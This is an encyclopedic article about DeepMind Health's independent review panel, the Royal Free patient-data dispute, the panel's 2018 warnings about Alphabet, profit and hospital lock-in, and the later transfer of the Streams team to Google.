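# The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's 2018 report and its warnings about Google

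## The panel and the dispute over patient records, 2015 to 2017

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was a group of outside experts who scrutinised DeepMind's work with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company and sister company of Google, chose the members and met their costs. The panel published two annual reports, in July 2017 and June 2018. In the second, it asked how DeepMind's health business would make money, whether Google's parent company could override DeepMind's promises about patient data, and whether hospitals might become unable to leave DeepMind's systems. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would join Google. The panel's questions arose from a dispute over the records of about 1.6 million patients at one London hospital trust.

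Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech*, an article on the trade news site Digital Health, gives the price as £360 million. Google later reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a separate legal entity within that group. DeepMind could therefore tell patients that it did not share their data with Google, but critics could reply that Alphabet owned both companies. DeepMind announced its health unit, DeepMind Health, on 24 February 2016 (DeepMind, 2016), when it had already been working with a hospital for seven months.

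### Streams and the Royal Free's records

The unit's first product, Streams, was designed to help clinicians respond to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can end in dialysis or death. Between 13 and 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital have it, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), and in its early stages it causes few or no symptoms. Doctors find it mainly through a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys stop clearing it. NHS England had already issued a standard algorithm that flags a worrying rise over a patient's baseline. But clinicians had to find time to look up results on an office computer, which could cause delays of hours or days. Streams sent the algorithm's alerts to a phone or tablet, along with the patient's history. It used no AI, although DeepMind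 expected to add AI alerts later.

Clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that runs the Royal Free and its associated hospitals, approached DeepMind in July 2015. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) is the most detailed account of what followed, and it is critical. Julia Powles is a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson is the journalist who broke the story in *New Scientist*. On 29 September 2015 the trust and Suleyman, for Google UK Limited, signed an eight-page agreement. The transfer of patient records began on 18 November without the patients being told. The records identified patients by name or other details, went back more than five years and included every blood test, as well as admissions and procedures unrelated to the kidneys, such as setting broken bones.

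The contract also went well beyond kidney alerts, allowing DeepMind to build diagnostic and decision-support tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not exclude AI or require DeepMind to keep the records apart from Google's other data. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt its sincerity, but found almost nothing in the contract to back the promise. The public learned the scale of the transfer only on 29 April 2016, from Hodson's article. In November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a much fuller contract that no longer included Google UK as a party.

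The legal dispute was over whether the data sharing counted as "direct care". Staff who treat a patient can generally assume consent to share that patient's records among themselves. The trust and DeepMind argued that this covered everyone in the dataset, because the algorithm needs a baseline and any former patient might return. Powles and Hodson answered that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of every NHS patient. Kidney injury affected about one in six in-patients by the trust's own figures, and some people in the dataset had never had the relevant blood test or had since died. Powles and Hodson also suggested a narrower design, in which the app would fetch a patient's history only after a kidney blood test. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, told the trust in February 2017 that DeepMind had received the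 data on an "inappropriate legal basis", as Digital Health reported in *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017).

### The Information Commissioner's ruling

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded that patients "would not have reasonably expected" such a use of their records. Someone who had gone to the emergency department could hardly have foreseen that an outside company would use the visit to test a mobile app. Her letter to the trust, from which Digital Health quoted in *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017), identified breaches of four of the Act's principles:

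- The processing was neither fair nor lawful, and it breached the common law duty of confidence.
- The trust had not shown that it needed to hand over so many records.
- Patients who did not know about the processing could not object to it.
- The contract did not control the company's handling of the data tightly enough.

Denham also rejected the direct care argument. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted her concern that the trust had begun without first assessing the privacy risks.

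Denham ruled against the trust because she treated the Royal Free as the data controller and DeepMind as a data processor. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, while a processor handles it on the controller's instructions, and the 1998 Act placed the legal duties on the controller. Powles and Hodson had written a few months earlier that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, since it decided so much about how to store, structure and analyse the records. Lawyers at A&O Shearman took nearly the opposite view in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. They called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring", because most of the same faults would have arisen had the hospital built and tested the app alone. That seems right about the failure to inform patients, but it is less persuasive about the contract, whose loose terms mattered because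 another company held the data.

The ICO imposed no fine. *Royal Free* (2017), its press release announcing the ruling, lists what the trust had to do instead: establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit. The trust signed an undertaking to do so and published the audit in June 2018. Streams stayed in use. DeepMind had no legal breach to answer for, but in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), Suleyman and Dominic King, the unit's clinical lead, accepted some of the blame. They wrote that DeepMind had underestimated the rules around patient data and had seen its work as technology for clinicians, with too little thought for its accountability to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better,"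 they added.

### How the panel worked

In the same post, Suleyman and King offered the panel as evidence of good faith and wrote that DeepMind had invited its members "long before any regulatory or media criticism". But the Science Media Centre wrote in *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* that DeepMind had formed the panel in June 2016 in response to criticism. Both accounts are partly right. DeepMind announced the plan for independent reviewers at the unit's launch in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* article, but the panel first met in June, after the criticism had begun. In an email on 6 July, which Caldicott (2016) passed on to the Royal Free, the panel's chair told the National Data Guardian that the members had "recently been asked to serve".

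That chair was Julian Huppert, a former MP who ran a policy institute at Jesus College, Cambridge. The other eight were:

- Mike Bracken, who had led digital services for the UK government
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot and patient-safety campaigner
- Elisabeth Buggins, who had chaired NHS bodies
- Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist
- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*
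- Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist
- Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts
- Sir John Tooke, professor of medicine at University College London

Suleyman picked the panel's members himself. He wrote in the panel's first report that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading to do without non-disclosure agreements. Members signed a short pledge instead. They worked unpaid, elected their own chair, set their own agenda and could talk to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the excess. In return, it asked only for an annual report.

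These were generous terms for a company to give its critics, and the panel knew of no other firm that had done the same. But Powles and Hodson argued that members hand-picked by DeepMind were unlikely to disagree with it on fundamentals, and that the prestige of the association was itself a reward. They thought such a board could at best supplement outside regulators with a view from the inside, and at worst crowd out more sceptical scrutiny.

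### The first report and its critics

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO's ruling. (The second report puts the gap at one day, but the ICO's press release and the post by Suleyman and King (2017), *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, confirm the dates.) The first report describes the regulator's investigation as unfinished, so the panel had evidently written it before seeing the ruling. On the patient records, the panel relied on a legal opinion it had commissioned from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts with the trust or breached confidence. Any remaining legal problem was therefore the Royal Free's responsibility, and the panel declined to comment further on it, though it criticised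 the original agreement as unclear. Wainman thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

Much of the rest was favourable. A security firm, First Base Technologies, spent two weeks on DeepMind's systems and found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. The panel was more doubtful about Streams moving to hospitals that had not helped to design it, where staff might see it as one more computer system "parachuted in". It also worried that managers could use the app's data to monitor how quickly individual clinicians responded to alerts, or that the data might appear in litigation. Its most concrete recommendation was that DeepMind publish all future public-sector contracts with few or no redactions. In its reply, *Independent Reviewers*, DeepMind Health agreed to do so for every NHS contract. It conceded less on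 staff monitoring, answering that existing hospital systems already time-stamped what clinicians did.

Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the model in comments that the Science Media Centre collected. He singled out the panel's access, its separate budget and the absence of non-disclosure agreements, and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same. He also suggested choosing future members through an open application process.

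The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to regulators about the project in 2016, thought the report close to worthless. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said the reviewers had managed not to criticise DeepMind by avoiding "all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". Some of the criticism went too far. Booth attacked the panel for ignoring four breaches that the ICO had announced only two days earlier, and medConfidential wrote as though the ICO had found DeepMind itself in breach, which it had not. The main complaint is harder to dismiss. Huppert had asked Caldicott a year earlier whether Streams counted as direct care, so the panel knew that this was the difficult question. Yet it asked its lawyer about DeepMind's own liability, and when the lawyer found none, it left others to decide whether the whole arrangement was lawful.

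Quartz's report from the launch briefing supports the objection more strongly than medConfidential's own statement does. Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to explain afterwards that Streams used no AI. Huppert gave his interpretation of why DeepMind had stepped back from its early AI plans for the NHS, but the panel then acknowledged that it had never discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free had changed. Jon Baines, who chaired a national association of data protection officers, broadly approved of the findings but pointed out that the panel had no data protection specialist.

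### New terms

The panel also complained that unpaid work on this scale could not last. In its first report, it considered several ways to pay members, including money from an outside foundation, which it described as "more independent". It preferred a fee from DeepMind, on the understanding that members would serve fixed terms and be appointed more independently. The fee was £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director of an NHS body, and members could give it to charity.

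Appointments to the panel did not become much more independent. Under the terms in the panel's second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), its chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman had held that post in July 2017, so the change added a nomination stage without moving the final decision. The panel also agreed to DeepMind's request for at least five working days' notice of anything it meant to publish outside its annual report, and for a chance to respond. This did not give DeepMind a veto, and many auditors show their findings to the organisation concerned before they publish. But it did limit the freedom to speak at any time that the members had advertised a year before, and Huppert's foreword to the same report still described the annual report as DeepMind's only stipulation.

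By June 2018 the panel had named three new members to replace Bracken, Bromiley and Horton: David Lock, a barrister; Maxine Mackintosh of the network One HealthTech; and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of health charities. Huppert was about to step down as chair under the panel's term limit, so the second report was his last. In it, the panel turned to DeepMind Health's business model, a subject it had put off in 2017.

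## What the June 2018 report said about Google, profit and monopoly

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel published its second report on 15 June 2018. The chapter on the business model is only two pages long, but it was the subject of BloombergQuint's headline that day, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). The panel wrote soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had acquired vast amounts of Facebook users' data. It thought the public had turned against the large technology companies and would naturally ask how a company so close to Google expected to make money from working with medical records.

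### Where the money would come from

The panel first considered the sources of income that would most alarm patients, and said it had seen no sign that DeepMind Health planned to sell data, raw or depersonalised, or use it to tune advertising. Every contract it had reviewed restricted what DeepMind could do with the data.

That left several possibilities. DeepMind Health might accept that it would never make a profit in Britain and use its experience there to earn money abroad. It might exist to build the DeepMind or Alphabet brand, or to bring customers to other Google services such as cloud storage. It might even be a charitable venture. The panel had discussed the question with DeepMind in detail, and did not choose between these possibilities because it knew that the company had not settled some of the answers.

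A supplier's motive matters to a hospital. A supplier that wants publicity may lose interest once the publicity fades, while one that wants to sell cloud storage has a reason to move records onto Google's servers. There was some evidence that DeepMind wanted something other than fees. In January 2016 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Royal Free that was not legally binding. Powles and Hodson concluded from it that DeepMind mainly wanted a place to test its products, guidance on what to build and, above all, data for machine learning research.

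DeepMind gave part of an answer in a self-assessment that the panel printed in the same report. In the near term, it would charge hospitals "a fair fee", as other suppliers did, and where possible tie payment to measurable improvements in patients' outcomes and experience. It would reinvest profits in its long-term mission. In that self-assessment, DeepMind did not say how much hospitals would pay or what return Alphabet expected. King (2018) left the longer-term model for a later date in his reply to the panel, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

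The panel argued for openness mainly as a way to prevent public suspicion. It said people had used free online services for years before asking what the companies gained, and many now felt foolish for not having asked sooner. If DeepMind Health stayed silent, the panel warned, these people would assume it had a hidden agenda, and that belief would be hard to change. The panel itself did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden agenda.

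The report also gave a more practical reason, which seems stronger. If one generation received a service for little or nothing, the next might face excessive charges or a loss of control as a result. Even if a supplier's motives are honest, a hospital cannot judge that risk without knowing how the supplier plans to recover its costs.

### Promises that Alphabet could overrule

The panel then asked whether DeepMind Health could refuse if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do. It also asked how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left. The law would still apply in either case. But the panel had spent much of its effort on the steps DeepMind had taken beyond its legal duties, and it asked whether all of this could "be ended" at the owner's wish.

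Contracts gave patients some protection by making DeepMind a data processor, bound by the trusts' instructions. The agreement with Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, the second trust to sign up for Streams, also did not allow the use of AI, according to the trust's *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care*. A new chief executive would need the trust's consent to change these terms, and an order from Alphabet would not release DeepMind from them.

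DeepMind's other commitments had no such backing. It had promised to publish its NHS contracts, to reinvest its profits and to keep working with the panel, whose existence depended on such a promise. When it announced its breast cancer research, it also promised that the NHS would share in the value of any resulting technology, perhaps through discounts. DeepMind's managers had made these promises voluntarily, and their successors could withdraw them. Alphabet owned DeepMind and could replace any managers who refused to do so.

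DeepMind could have protected more of its promises by writing them into its contracts, where a trust could enforce them. Powles and Hodson had found little or no legal basis for DeepMind's assurances about Google in the 2015 agreement with the Royal Free, but by 2018 every contract the panel had read clearly restricted how data could be used. The panel urged DeepMind to entrench its separation from Alphabet "more robustly" but did not propose a method. Contracts with hospitals would have achieved only part of this, because they could hold DeepMind to its duties towards a trust but could not stop Alphabet from reorganising the business.

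### What "never be connected" meant

DeepMind Health stated on its website that data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services". This promise was unclear. Most readers would probably have taken it to mean that nobody would match a patient's hospital record to that person's Google account or use the record to sell advertising. The panel accepted that DeepMind had no plans to use data for advertising. But Google's cloud is also a Google service, so the promise could equally mean that DeepMind would never store or process data there.

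In November 2017, DeepMind Health joined a breast cancer project with a group of institutions led by the Cancer Research UK centre at Imperial College London. The project aimed to find out whether machine learning could detect signs of cancer in mammograms, beginning with old images from about 7,500 women. The panel noted that the project would use a Google cloud service, which might lead some people to think that DeepMind had already broken its promise. It did not object to the cloud itself, which many large companies used because of its high security, but it asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise covered.

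DeepMind had a reasonable defence. The mammograms carried no information that could identify the women, and research groups around the world had been using the collection for years. The records in Streams did identify patients, and DeepMind kept them in a separate British data centre. If the promise applied only to Streams, the breast cancer project did not break it, but the sentence on the website referred simply to "data".

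The panel also concentrated on data storage, which was the easier half of the problem. A company can rent storage from Google without letting Google's staff work with the data. A joint research project is harder to reconcile with the words "never be connected", and DeepMind's *Applying machine learning to mammography screening for breast cancer* (2017) describes one with Google's own health research team. The other partners had wanted that team's expertise as well as Google's computing power.

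Other versions of the promise differed in what they ruled out. An earlier one, which Powles and Hodson quote, ruled out any link or association with Google "accounts, products or services", which plainly includes Google's cloud. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust told its patients that their data could never be "combined" with Google services or accounts. That is narrower, because a company can store records on Google's servers without combining them with anything. None of these versions covered what would happen if the people running Streams became Google employees.

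### How a hospital could become locked in

The panel's warning about monopoly would have applied to DeepMind Health even without Google behind it. Many technology companies lock customers into systems that are difficult to replace. The panel did not want hospitals to be forced to stay with DeepMind Health after doing so had stopped making financial or clinical sense.

Lock-in usually builds up gradually. A hospital trains its staff on an app and organises their work around its alerts. Engineers connect the app to the hospital's records, and other software comes to rely on the same connections. Each step makes leaving more expensive. If changing supplier would cost a trust £1 million in new software, retraining and disruption, the existing supplier could charge almost £1 million more than an equally good rival and the trust would still not save money by leaving. The question of profit therefore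 matters even when the introductory price is low, because a customer that cannot leave has to accept later increases.

Streams itself was fairly easy to leave. In November 2016 the Royal Free (2016) sent Caldicott its prepared answers for journalists, *Key Q&A for media*. In them, the trust said that Streams would supplement its existing systems and that it would not turn any of them off. The agreement ran until 2021, and unless the two sides extended it, DeepMind would return or destroy the data before then.

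The panel was also reassured by DeepMind's use of FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), an open standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into standard units called resources, such as a patient, a device or an observation. Programs request these through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for requesting data from other software. A developer who has written an app for FHIR should not have to rebuild it for every hospital's database, which the panel expected would help small companies enter the market. DeepMind also intended to build many features of Streams as modules that a hospital could easily replace with others, so DeepMind would have to "rely on being the best to stay in business".

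But an open standard determines only how systems exchange data. Somebody still has to run the server that answers the requests, and whoever runs it has some power over everyone who connects. The United States addressed both issues in a federal rule issued in May 2020. According to *The 21st Century Cures Act*, a paper on competition between health apps, the rule standardised FHIR and limited when hospitals and suppliers of record systems could block the exchange of information. Suppliers and hospital groups lobbied hard against it, which the paper takes as a sign that control over data and revenue was at stake.

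DeepMind planned to provide this connecting layer as well as the app. At Imperial, its API would manage the flow of information between the trust's patient records and mobile apps, including those of other companies. DeepMind (2016) said the arrangement was similar to the one at the Royal Free. In announcing the deal, DeepMind (2016) had presented the Royal Free's new infrastructure as a benefit to competitors that would "dramatically reduce the barrier to entry" for developers. But the technology news site TechCrunch reported that the Royal Free contract routed connections through DeepMind's servers and barred connections to other FHIR servers.

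If TechCrunch read the contract correctly, its terms would affect a competitor such as a small company that wants to sell the Royal Free an app for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. This would be true even if the company built the app to the FHIR standard and the doctors liked it.

- If the trust runs its own FHIR server, it gives the company access, and the app requests the test results it needs. DeepMind has no part in the arrangement.
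- If every request has to pass through DeepMind's server, the company depends on a competitor that may be planning a sepsis feature of its own. DeepMind's engineers set up the connection and keep it running. If the trust later drops DeepMind, the sepsis app loses its supply of data until someone builds a replacement.

In the second case, the trust could use its authority as data controller to instruct DeepMind to share the records with the other company. But that authority covers the use of data, and it might not help much with a slow connection, a high fee or a missing type of record. A single server may well be easier to secure and monitor than several, as DeepMind could argue, but the competitor would be just as dependent on DeepMind.

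Swappable modules do not solve this problem, because a hospital could replace every part of the Streams app and still rely on DeepMind's underlying server. The panel's report linked to the Royal Free contract, but its discussion of monopoly did not consider who would control the connections. This is the weakest part of the chapter, because the panel treated the open standard as evidence that the market would be open too.

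Powles and Hodson had identified the data as another source of market power. The first company to train its algorithms on NHS records gains a lead, and rivals have less and less reason to repeat the work, even though they could in principle. They had heard anecdotal reports that start-ups were already avoiding areas where DeepMind was active. They also pointed out that DeepMind would keep the algorithms it developed in its research with hospitals.

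The panel had some evidence against the risk of DeepMind monopolising the data. Moorfields Eye Hospital, which had supplied DeepMind with eye scans, kept control of the cleaned-up dataset from their project. It could share the dataset with other organisations or stop DeepMind from using it, and researchers had already presented eight posters based on the data at an international conference. DeepMind had also promised to publish details of its algorithms in scientific journals, but a published description of an algorithm is much less useful to a competitor than the trained system.

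### The recommendations and the 12 principles

The panel ended the chapter with three recommendations:

- DeepMind Health "should be transparent about its business model".
- It should "specify exactly how they will work with other elements of Alphabet", and also state "what data could ever be transferred to them".
- It should "investigate ways to ensure that public commitments can be relied on" if its managers are replaced or Alphabet decides otherwise, even when the law does not enforce those commitments.

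None of the three addresses lock-in. The panel had accepted DeepMind's technical plans as sufficient for the time being, and it left competition to 12 principles it had written for DeepMind Health and for health technology companies in general. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year. Eight cover public engagement, safe design, evidence, employment, legal and ethical conduct, privacy, security, and the freedom of staff to raise concerns, and the other four directly concern money and power.

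| Principle | What the panel expected | How DeepMind Health responded |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to data providers | Patients and health bodies should benefit appropriately from what a company learns from their data | It could offer free or discounted products, direct payments, a share of revenue or improved datasets |
| Anti-monopoly | A company should encourage competitors and make its systems work with theirs through open APIs | It used FHIR, did not ask its partners to work with it exclusively, and supported start-ups |
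| Reasonable profit | A company should not exploit its position to make excessive profits from the public sector, and should open its books on contracts as far as possible | It would charge a fair fee, linked to results where possible |
| Transparency | A company should be open about its work and contracts, within the limits of privacy | It published its contracts, had set up the panel, and was developing a log of data use that nobody could alter later |

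The responses avoided the most demanding parts. DeepMind did not mention opening its accounts, which would have let hospitals compare its prices with its costs. It listed ways to repay the NHS for providing data but committed to none of them, and argued that much of the value came from its own expertise. Powles and Hodson had warned against leaving the question of repayment until later, when hospitals might already be locked in. They suggested giving the NHS a stake in the products, or a binding agreement to supply them free or at a discount.

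DeepMind's response on transparency also strengthened the case for the panel's first recommendation. The company had held workshops with patients, the public and NHS staff to develop a set of values. Participants cared less about published contracts than about DeepMind's plans and priorities, which the company had not yet explained.

### The rest of the report

The panel was much more positive about other areas, especially public engagement, which it thought had improved most since 2017. It commissioned a review from Simon Denegri, a national director for public involvement in health research, who judged DeepMind Health a leader in its field. DeepMind had set up a user group of more than 50 patients and carers. But the group lacked ethnic and social diversity, and DeepMind paid its members in shopping vouchers, which the panel thought put poorer people at a disadvantage. There was still a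 "very notable gap" in what DeepMind told the public about Google. Two usability reviews found that Streams had become easier to use. For example, DeepMind had replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button for responding to alerts with three clearer options. The panel still wanted tests with a wider range of staff and in worse conditions, and it still worried that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if they received too many.

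The panel considered the security problems from 2017 closed and saw no need for another audit that year, although DeepMind's own response listed several of the fixes as still planned. The panel reported that the audit required by the ICO, carried out by the law firm Linklaters, found the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful but in need of some improvements. Early figures for Streams looked promising, but the panel declined to make a formal judgement on whether it worked until it had seen a rigorous evaluation, which it expected within a year. It was also waiting for formal evaluations of DeepMind's research on eye scans and on planning radiotherapy for head and neck cancer.

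## DeepMind's reply, the move to Google and the end of the panel, June 2018 to April 2019

DeepMind Health replied to the panel on 15 June 2018, the day the report came out, in a post by Dominic King. It readily accepted the practical criticisms, saying it would test Streams with a wider range of clinicians and patients and deal with the lack of diversity in its user group. It had already appointed a full-time information governance manager. It said much less about the recommendations on money and Alphabet, and King's post did not mention Alphabet or Google.

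### The reply to the three recommendations

The panel had asked DeepMind Health to be open about its business model, but King put this off. He wrote that the company was still working on its long-term plans and would share them once they were "further ahead". It had not charged for the early stages of its work because it first wanted to prove that its technology improved care and reduced costs. It hoped that its later prices would depend at least partly on the benefits to hospitals.

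Payment by results is difficult to arrange because the hospital and the supplier have to agree on what counts as a benefit, measure it before and after the app arrives, and work out how much of the change the app caused. At the Royal Free, a dedicated kidney team responded to the alerts, so any faster recovery might have been due more to the team than to the software. The trust's evaluation was going to cover the length and severity of kidney injuries, transfers to intensive care, readmissions and survival, but the results were not yet out, so DeepMind could hardly have set a price based on outcomes. It could still have said what return Alphabet expected, since that did not depend on any clinical result.

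DeepMind had gone slightly further in the self-assessment that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel printed in its report. It said that the unit had to earn "a reasonable rate of return", which seems to rule out the panel's suggestion that the unit might be a charitable venture, but it gave no figure. It would begin with ordinary fees because health systems still paid suppliers for services rather than results. On repaying the NHS for its data, DeepMind pointed out that putting records into a usable form took time and effort. This was true, but it also suited DeepMind in bargaining, because the more of the value it credited to its own work, the less it would owe to hospitals.

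The panel had also wanted to know how DeepMind Health would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data it could ever transfer. King did not answer this. He came closest when he said that DeepMind could use patient data only on the trusts' instructions, which implied that none could go to Google unless a trust agreed. That was a real limit, but patients could not tell from it what DeepMind might ask the trusts to agree to.

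The remaining recommendation was to find a way to make DeepMind's promises hold if its managers left or Alphabet overruled them. King said DeepMind would look for ways to give more "clarity about the binding legal frameworks" and would keep publishing its contracts. But the panel already knew that the contracts were binding and was asking about everything else. King proposed nothing that would have bound Alphabet, such as an undertaking from Alphabet or a rule requiring outsiders to approve any change to the promises. He also did not mention that DeepMind's founders were negotiating privately with Google for more independence.

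### Huppert's interviews

In its report, the panel had asked DeepMind to "investigate ways" of making its commitments reliable, but Julian Huppert was blunter in interviews. He said that DeepMind needed to make its assurances about Google binding and public, BloombergQuint reported. Mustafa Suleyman had given the assurances, and Huppert thought that without this step people could not be certain they would outlast Suleyman.

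Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands* summarises Huppert's interview with the *Financial Times*. He said DeepMind had no revenue and would eventually have to prove its value to its parent company, Alphabet. He wanted it to commit to a business model, either as a non-profit or with a reasonable profit. Otherwise, he said, Alphabet might push it to use its access to data to make monopoly profits, and DeepMind would have to bring in substantial revenue or share its data and algorithms.

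This could happen even if everyone at DeepMind was sincere. The company had 100 people working only on health care, and its published contracts showed that it had done most of the work for free. The longer that lasted, the more Alphabet would spend and the more reason it would have to want a return. Huppert was therefore pleased that DeepMind intended to charge something, but he wanted it to tell the NHS the terms as soon as possible, before hospitals came to depend on a system they could not afford.

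He had few complaints about how DeepMind was behaving at the time. He told Bloomberg, "We are trying to hold DeepMind to a very high standard," and he thought it was doing "an excellent job overall".

### The legal audit of Streams

Two days before the panel's report, the Royal Free published the Linklaters audit, which found the trust's current use of Streams lawful. According to Royal Free London, the lawyers found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction, and found nothing to cast doubt on its security. Three of their recommendations concerned DeepMind, as King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, explained:

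- The contract should oblige DeepMind to tell the trust if it thought an instruction broke data protection law.
- DeepMind should continue to check the activity of staff who could reach the systems remotely.
- The trust should end its January 2016 memorandum of understanding with DeepMind, the document that Powles and Hodson had read as evidence of the company's wider ambitions.

King agreed to the contract change and to ending the memorandum, which he described as no longer relevant.

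In one of its *Press releases*, the campaign group medConfidential objected that the lawyers had excluded any "historical review of issues arising prior to the date of our appointment". They therefore did not explain why the trust had needed to hand over 1.6 million records. medConfidential also complained that the trust was still copying eight years of data on every patient, including more than a million past patients, because its systems could not supply records live. It asked whether the trust would delete the surplus once its systems could do so. Linklaters had partly justified the copying by patients' "vital interests", a legal ground that covers the protection of life. medConfidential replied that an emergency which might never happen was not a vital interest of any actual patient.

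The audit's exclusion of past arrangements is easy to defend, because the ICO had already ruled on them and had asked the trust to audit its current ones. medConfidential (2018), in its timeline of the affair, blamed DeepMind for leaving out the relevant questions, but the Royal Free commissioned the audit. The complaint about past patients is stronger, because the trust still held their records in June 2018.

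The ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, said that it could not endorse a third party's audit and was taking legal advice on medical confidentiality, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*. Linklaters had concluded in the audit that a hospital could lawfully use confidential records to test an app if this was genuinely necessary. The ICO had ruled against the trust on a similar question a year earlier.

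On 9 August, Denham (2018) asked Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, for her opinion. Caldicott replied on 21 August, expressing "fundamental disagreement" with the audit. Linklaters had argued that sharing a record does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018) thought the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect. The choice of test could decide whether sharing records for Streams breached confidence, because a doctor might see nothing wrong in giving them to a secure supplier testing a safety tool, while a patient who had come in with a broken wrist might be astonished to learn of it.

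Caldicott supported her view by noting that Linklaters relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised data that was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, and that later judgments gave more weight to patients' expectations. She also repeated her view that testing the app on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care, because nobody could rely on Streams to treat patients until the tests were over. She acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the common law, and she welcomed the audit's evidence that Streams helped clinicians.

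Just before publication, the panel had added a note to its report saying that the audit's findings agreed with the panel's own legal advice. Caldicott's letter shows that the point was still in dispute, but the letter did not become public until 2019, according to medConfidential's timeline. In July 2019, the ICO told the Royal Free that it had no outstanding concerns about the "current processing" of data in Streams, which left open whether the earlier testing had breached patients' confidence.

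### The announcement of 13 November 2018

Five months after the panel's report, DeepMind announced in a post that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) called the move "a major milestone for DeepMind". The team would stay in London under King but become part of Google Health, a new unit in California. David Feinberg, who had run Geisinger, a large American health group, headed the new unit.

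DeepMind kept its medical research, including the work on eye disease and breast cancer. A spokesperson told the *Financial Times* (in an article reprinted by BIIA, a trade association for information companies) that if this research led to products, the company would explore them with Google. The contracts with hospitals did not move to Google that day. "Nothing changes until Trusts consent", King told The Verge in a statement (*Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app*, 2018), adding that trusts would first carry out any necessary engagement with patients.

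DeepMind argued that the move would help it expand the use of Streams. It had agreements covering ten NHS hospitals, but only the Royal Free was using the app with patients. Google had experience of building products for billions of people, and DeepMind had already passed it other work, such as software that saved power in data centres and on Android phones. A research company was probably poorly suited to running an app that its owners wanted to sell around the world. But the panel had requested this sort of information in June, when it asked how DeepMind Health would work with the rest of Alphabet.

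The announcement also changed the plans for Streams. DeepMind had repeatedly stressed that the app contained no AI, but now wanted to turn it into "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". The Verge could not find out whether Google would run AI on the Royal Free's 1.6 million records. At Imperial, at least, the existing contract did not permit AI, so the trust would have to agree to new terms.

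### Whether DeepMind broke its promise

Julia Powles, who with Hal Hodson had written the critical study of the Royal Free deal, responded the same day. In a tweet that Gizmodo (2018) reproduced, she wrote that DeepMind had promised "repeatedly, unconditionally" never to connect people's health data to Google, and called the announcement "trust demolition". DeepMind insisted that the hospitals still controlled the data, but she dismissed this as semantics, telling The Verge that "the whole Streams app is now a Google product".

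Phil Booth of medConfidential blamed DeepMind's owners. He said DeepMind Health's staff had promised not to give data to Google, so the owners had "handed the Health team to Google, data included". ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* quotes this comment and DeepMind's answer that its contracts and data-sharing agreements were still in force and unchanged. Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College London, saw a competition problem as well as a privacy one.

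Huppert, who had stepped down as the panel's chair, sided with DeepMind. "People's data remains under the strict control of the NHS hospitals," he told the *Financial Times*, and he was confident this would not change. Bloomberg Law's *Google Taking Over Health Records Raises Patient Privacy Fears* (2018) reported that Google said it would keep the data ring-fenced, but described the move as a reversal of DeepMind's earlier pledge to stay separate.

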